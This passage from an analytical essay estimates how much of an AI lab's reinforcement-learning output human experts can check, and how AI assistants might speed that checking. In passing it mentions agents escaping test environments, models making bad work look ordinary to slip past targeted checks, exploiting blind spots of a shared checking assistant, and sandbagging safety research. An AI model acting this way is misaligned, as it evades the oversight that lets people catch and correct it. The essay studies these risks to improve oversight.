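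Training on small amounts of human data sometimes made performance worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and recovered only with about 6,000. One widely used human dataset also performed much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted its topics. These results don't show that deep checks are poor value, because $1.30 would buy only 28 seconds of an expert's time at $167 an hour. The results were also judged by a model, which agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other but could share the preferences of the model that labelled the artificial data.

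Researchers disagree about whether to mix cheap and expensive labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures costing $13,000 did no better on average than the better single source, and sometimes did worse than both. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) proves, for a statistical model of learning, that a carefully chosen mixture of correct labels and human preferences makes the best use of a fixed budget. Mallen and Belrose's results suggest that how the labels are combined may explain the disagreement. They trained on cheap labels first and good ones afterwards, while Banerjee and colleagues put both sources in one dataset. A lab with few expert verdicts should probably keep them separate, so that the far more numerous cheap labels don't outweigh them.

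### How well checks find rare flaws

Suppose a lab uses a third of its 45,000 checks on randomly chosen rollouts, and all 15,000 turn out to be sound. If a fraction f of all rollouts were flawed, the chance of this happening would be (1 − f)^15,000. Setting that to 5% gives the largest flaw rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

f ≈ 3 / 15,000 = 0.02%

In a run of 5 million rollouts, 0.02% is 1,000. The calculation also assumes that every check is perfect. If two reviewers together miss 17% of flaws, as the SWE-bench estimate suggested, the limit rises to about 1,200 rollouts.

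The next table shows how likely random checks are to find at least one flawed rollout, assuming that experts recognise every flaw they see.

| Flawed rollouts in 5 million | 15,000 checks | 45,000 checks | 150,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Checkers can therefore easily catch a habit that appears in thousands of rollouts, but they will almost always miss an event that happens only once. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one flawed rollout can do. If a grader wrongly rewards 1,000 badly formatted memos out of 5 million, the finished model will hardly change. But if an agent breaks out of its test environment during training and damages another company's computers, the damage matters even if it happens only once. Rare flaws can also matter after release. A model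 that takes a harmful action in 0.02% of conversations would do so 200 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

Christiano describes this difference in his post *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may behave badly for a while in new circumstances, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

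In Christiano's formal version, the system makes T decisions, one decision can cost at most ρ, and retraining lags k decisions behind. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as the system makes more decisions, falling to a tenth with 100 times as many. But if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the limit is too high to be useful. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand its actions, because thousands of small steps can make things worse.

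Targeted checks don't support the 0.02% limit. If experts read the 15,000 most suspicious rollouts and find nothing wrong, they still know very little about the ones that looked normal. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation because the company reviewed only tasks that its model did not consistently solve. Zrnic and Candès's method can combine targeted and random checks, but only if every rollout has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

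A lab could therefore spend 30,000 checks on suspicious rollouts and choose the other 15,000 at random from the whole run. The targeted checks would probably find more errors, and the random ones would still support the 0.02% limit if they found no errors. The random sample matters most if a model learns to make bad work look ordinary, because a bad rollout that triggers no warnings would still have a 0.3% chance of reaching an expert.

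## Will the share that can be checked rise or fall?

The share of rollouts that experts can check in depth will probably fall over the next few years, because labs' spending on computing seems to be growing faster than their spending on human data. The trend could reverse mainly if AI help makes experts much faster at checking. Even if computing grows fairly slowly, such help would have to nearly halve the time per check within three years to hold the share steady.

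### Budgets and pay

OpenAI plans to raise its spending on experts and environments from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. That would be growth of about 52% a year (8^(1/5) ≈ 1.52), or 3.5-fold over three years. Such plans change quickly, and PC Gamer reported an earlier forecast in which OpenAI's data costs fell.

Spending may be growing faster than planned. Mercor's annualised revenue rose about fourfold, from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in November 2026. Some of that growth may be business taken from competitors such as Surge, whose revenue was no higher in January 2026 than in 2024.

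When experts' pay rises, a larger budget buys fewer extra hours. Mercor's average rate was $85 an hour in October 2025, and figures for autumn 2026 include $90 and $111, so pay rose by somewhere between 6% and 31% in about a year. If the budget grows by 52% a year, the hours it buys grow by 44% when pay rises 5% a year, and by 26% when pay rises 20%.

### Longer tasks

Work that takes a person longer to do usually takes longer to check. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating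 the model's success rate to the human times.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates of how quickly horizons are growing. The result depends heavily on the starting date.

| Models included | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, not far from the 404 minutes professionals needed for an average GDPval task. If horizons doubled every 131 days for three years, they would grow more than 300-fold, to about 1,750 hours, roughly a year's work. If reviewing took 27% as long as the work itself, as it did in GDPval, a reviewer would then spend nearly 12 weeks on one attempt.

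Labs have a reason to lengthen their training tasks as horizons grow, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes.

However, extrapolating this far is risky. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. People had completed only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026).

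The real work that models can do may be getting longer more slowly than the benchmark tasks they can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with internal data from Google and OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview could do about four hours' work with 80% success. In the internal data, models reached 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the models' favour.

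Even so, models are improving quickly on longer tasks at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A lab that trains on its own messy work would therefore already be using tasks of several hours, though probably not tasks of several months any time soon.

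### Expert hours against computing

Longer tasks also reduce the number of attempts to check, because a lab with a fixed amount of computing can run fewer of them. Suppose attempts become twice as long, and each takes twice as much computing and checking time. The lab can run half as many attempts and experts can check half as many, so the share they can check stays the same.

What matters for the share of rollouts is therefore the total amount of work the model does in training, however the lab divides it. If the lab keeps spending 3% of its yearly expert hours on deep checks in one run, then:

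growth in the checked share of rollouts = (growth in budget × speed-up from AI help) / (growth in pay × growth in the model's total work)

Each quantity is a multiple, such as 1.52 for growth of 52%. With pay rising 5% a year and no AI help, the share falls if the model's work grows by more than 44% a year. Task length doesn't cancel out when the share is measured in tasks. If a lab trains on the same number of tasks but they become twice as long, experts can check only half as many.

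Computing budgets are growing much faster than 44% a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but the figures include staff use of Claude and don't show how much went to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to grow more slowly, by a factor of 1.8, from $10.59 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026.

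The amount of work grows faster than spending if each attempt gets cheaper. Anthropic cut the cost per task by about 40% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the same money buys about 1.7 times as many tasks. If training attempts became 40% cheaper every year, spending 1.8 times as much would pay for three times as much work.

Much of this may go into longer attempts. Erdil and colleagues estimate that an average attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task takes about 20,000 tokens, and that an attempt at the most advanced training tasks of August 2025 takes about 100,000. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that attempts are getting five times longer each year. If that continued, a lab would need five times as many tokens each year just to make the same number of attempts.

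### Two scenarios for the next three years

The two scenarios below start from the base case of 180,000 checking hours, four hours per check, 150,000 tasks and 4.8 million rollouts. Both use OpenAI's planned budget growth and keep the number of tasks fixed. The other growth rates are assumptions guided by the evidence above.

| | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, growth per year | 52% | 52% |
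| Expert pay, growth per year | 5% | 20% |
| Length of attempts, growth per year | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Number of rollouts, growth per year | None | 1.5-fold |
| AI help by the third year | Cuts checking time to a quarter | None |
| **After three years:** | | |
| Checking hours (H) | 540,000 | 360,000 |
| Hours per check (h) | 5.8 | 32 |
| Deep checks | 93,000 | 11,000 |
| Rollouts | 4.8 million | 16.2 million |
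| **Checked share of tasks** | **62%** | **8%** |
| **Checked share of rollouts** | **1.9%** | **0.07%** |

Without AI help, a check in the first scenario would take 23 hours, and experts could cover only 15% of the tasks and 0.5% of the rollouts, about half of today's share. In the second scenario, AI help would have to make experts 13 times faster to keep the share of rollouts they can check at 0.9%.

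A bigger budget could also prevent the fall, but not for long. If spending on human data grew fourfold a year, as Mercor's revenue did, the share of rollouts that experts can check would rise even in the second scenario. But after three years, the lab would be spending $64 billion a year.

### Will labs pay more for each task?

Labs could also check a larger share of their tasks by buying fewer, better ones. In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds training tasks, predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They argue that data and computing are complements, so a lab that spends heavily on one and very little on the other wastes most of its money.

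Erdil and colleagues estimate $2,400 in computing per task, assuming that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at the price customers pay for Grok 4's output. In August 2025 an attempt used 100,000 tokens, so 64 attempts cost $96, or $480 over five runs. From this they concluded that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

The result depends on the number of attempts per question. Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would reduce the $2,400 to $600. Hard tasks may still need 64 or more.

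The token price is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues use the market price because a lab could sell the same computing to customers, and Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing capacity. But serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $2,400 of computing at market prices would cost the lab about $350.

Even if $2,400 is right, a lab shouldn't necessarily spend a similar amount on the task. A lab would be foolish to save $10 on a task if that ruined $2,400 of computing. But whether it should pay $2,000 instead of $500 depends on how much the extra $1,500 improves the model, which Mechanize doesn't estimate. Mechanize would also profit if labs took its advice. jsd quotes and agrees with a comment that makes a weaker claim, that it could be reasonable to keep spending on tasks and computing within the same order of magnitude.

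If Mechanize's price prediction is right, the share of tasks that experts check could rise a lot. With $360 million, a lab could buy 720,000 tasks at $500 each or 150,000 at $2,400. The higher price leaves room for a $670 deep check of every task, while at $500 the check would cost more than the task. Barber and Denain heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, which is mostly below Mechanize's prediction.

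Prices could stay down, or rise without the extra money going to expert time. A lab can reuse an environment, so a $20,000 copy of a website that supports 1,000 tasks adds only $20 to the cost of each, although environments can eventually become obsolete. Models can write tasks or extract them from public code, as DeepSeek did with GitHub. Vendors can also replace expert hours with computing. An expert hour costs a lab $167, which would pay for about 22 attempts at a task at $7.50 each. Those attempts might expose a broken test without anyone reading the code.

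### Can AI help experts check faster?

OpenAI tested AI-assisted checking in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that comments on mistakes in code. So that the flaws would be known in advance, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. To make the bugs difficult to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries.

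CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular software library works. McAleese and colleagues think some people could have done better than the model.

Other contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone but also reported more imaginary bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that they were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding what the model had missed.

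CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers working without the comments found such a fault in only 6% of cases. The comments made reviews about four times as productive, but in about three quarters of the cases CriticGPT flagged, the contractor still found no serious fault.

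The experiments didn't show whether CriticGPT saved time, or whether training on the assisted reviews produced a better model. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. The programs were also short, and nobody had to search through a large code base.

Newer models can save people time on some work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The same speed-up would shorten a four-hour check to about 2.2 hours. But participants could run the program to see at once whether a suggestion had worked, and a lawyer reviewing a memo has no such test.

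OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro is closer to the work of checking. If the engineers who reviewed the tasks were right, the separate review by AI agents and a researcher caught at most 80% of the broken tasks the engineers found. The agents and researcher also named lenient tests as the main problem less than half as often as the engineers did. The engineers had help from an automatic filter too, but they formed their own opinions first, which made it harder for them to just trust the filter.

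### When is a faster but less thorough check worth having?

Suppose AI help cuts the time for a check from four hours to two, but reviewers miss more faults. According to the SWE-bench estimate, two unaided reviewers catch about 83% of faulty tasks. The next table assumes that 30% of tasks are faulty and that experts have 180,000 hours, as in the base case.

| | Unaided | With help, catching 60% | With help, catching 40% |
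|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per check | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tasks checked | 45,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Faulty tasks found | 11,200 | 16,200 | 10,800 |

The faster check finds more faults overall as long as it catches at least half as many per task as the slower one, or about 42% of the faults. False alarms raise that threshold. If the assistant raises three false alarms per task and each takes 20 minutes to dismiss, the check takes three hours, and reviewers need to catch at least 62% of the faults for the assistant to be worth using.

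The balance also changes when a lab has enough hours to check everything. With 600,000 hours, unaided experts could check all 150,000 tasks and find about 37,000 of the 45,000 faulty ones. Assisted experts who catch 60% of faulty tasks per check could check every task twice in the same time. If the two checks missed faults independently, they would find about 38,000 faulty tasks. If both relied on the same assistant and missed the same faults, the second check would find nothing new, and the total would be only 27,000.

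Errors that every assisted check misses are especially dangerous in reinforcement learning because the model may learn to exploit them. For example, if an assistant never notices outdated law, even 100,000 assisted checks won't reveal that the model has started relying on outdated law, unless a reviewer looks independently.

### Flaws that are hard to confirm

An assistant can save an expert more time when most of that time goes to finding flaws rather than confirming them. In one of CriticGPT's examples, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in "/safedir_backup". A reviewer might overlook this for an hour, but can confirm it in a minute once somebody points it out. A lawyer can also quickly confirm the flaw in the German tenancy memo by opening the current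 statute and seeing that an email is enough.

Other flaws still take a lot of work to confirm. An assistant might suspect that an agent was holding back on safety research, but OpenAI could show this in GPT-6 Astra only by comparing many attempts at matched tasks. A mathematician may also need days to assess a claim that a long proof has a gap, especially if the model offers a plausible reply.

Suppose an assistant removes 90% of the time experts spend searching and none of the time they spend confirming. A four-hour check with three and a half hours of searching and half an hour of confirming would then take 51 minutes, a larger speed-up than the fourfold one in the rising scenario. A four-hour check with one hour of searching and three of confirming would still take more than three hours.

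Those savings also require experts to trust the assistant when it finds nothing. A reviewer can check a reported flaw directly, but has to repeat the search to confirm a report of no flaws. A lab can measure how far to trust such reports by having experts check a random sample of tasks without the assistant. If they found 300 faulty tasks in a sample of 1,000 and the assistant had flagged 240 of those, it would be catching about 80% of the faults people can find, give or take five percentage points.
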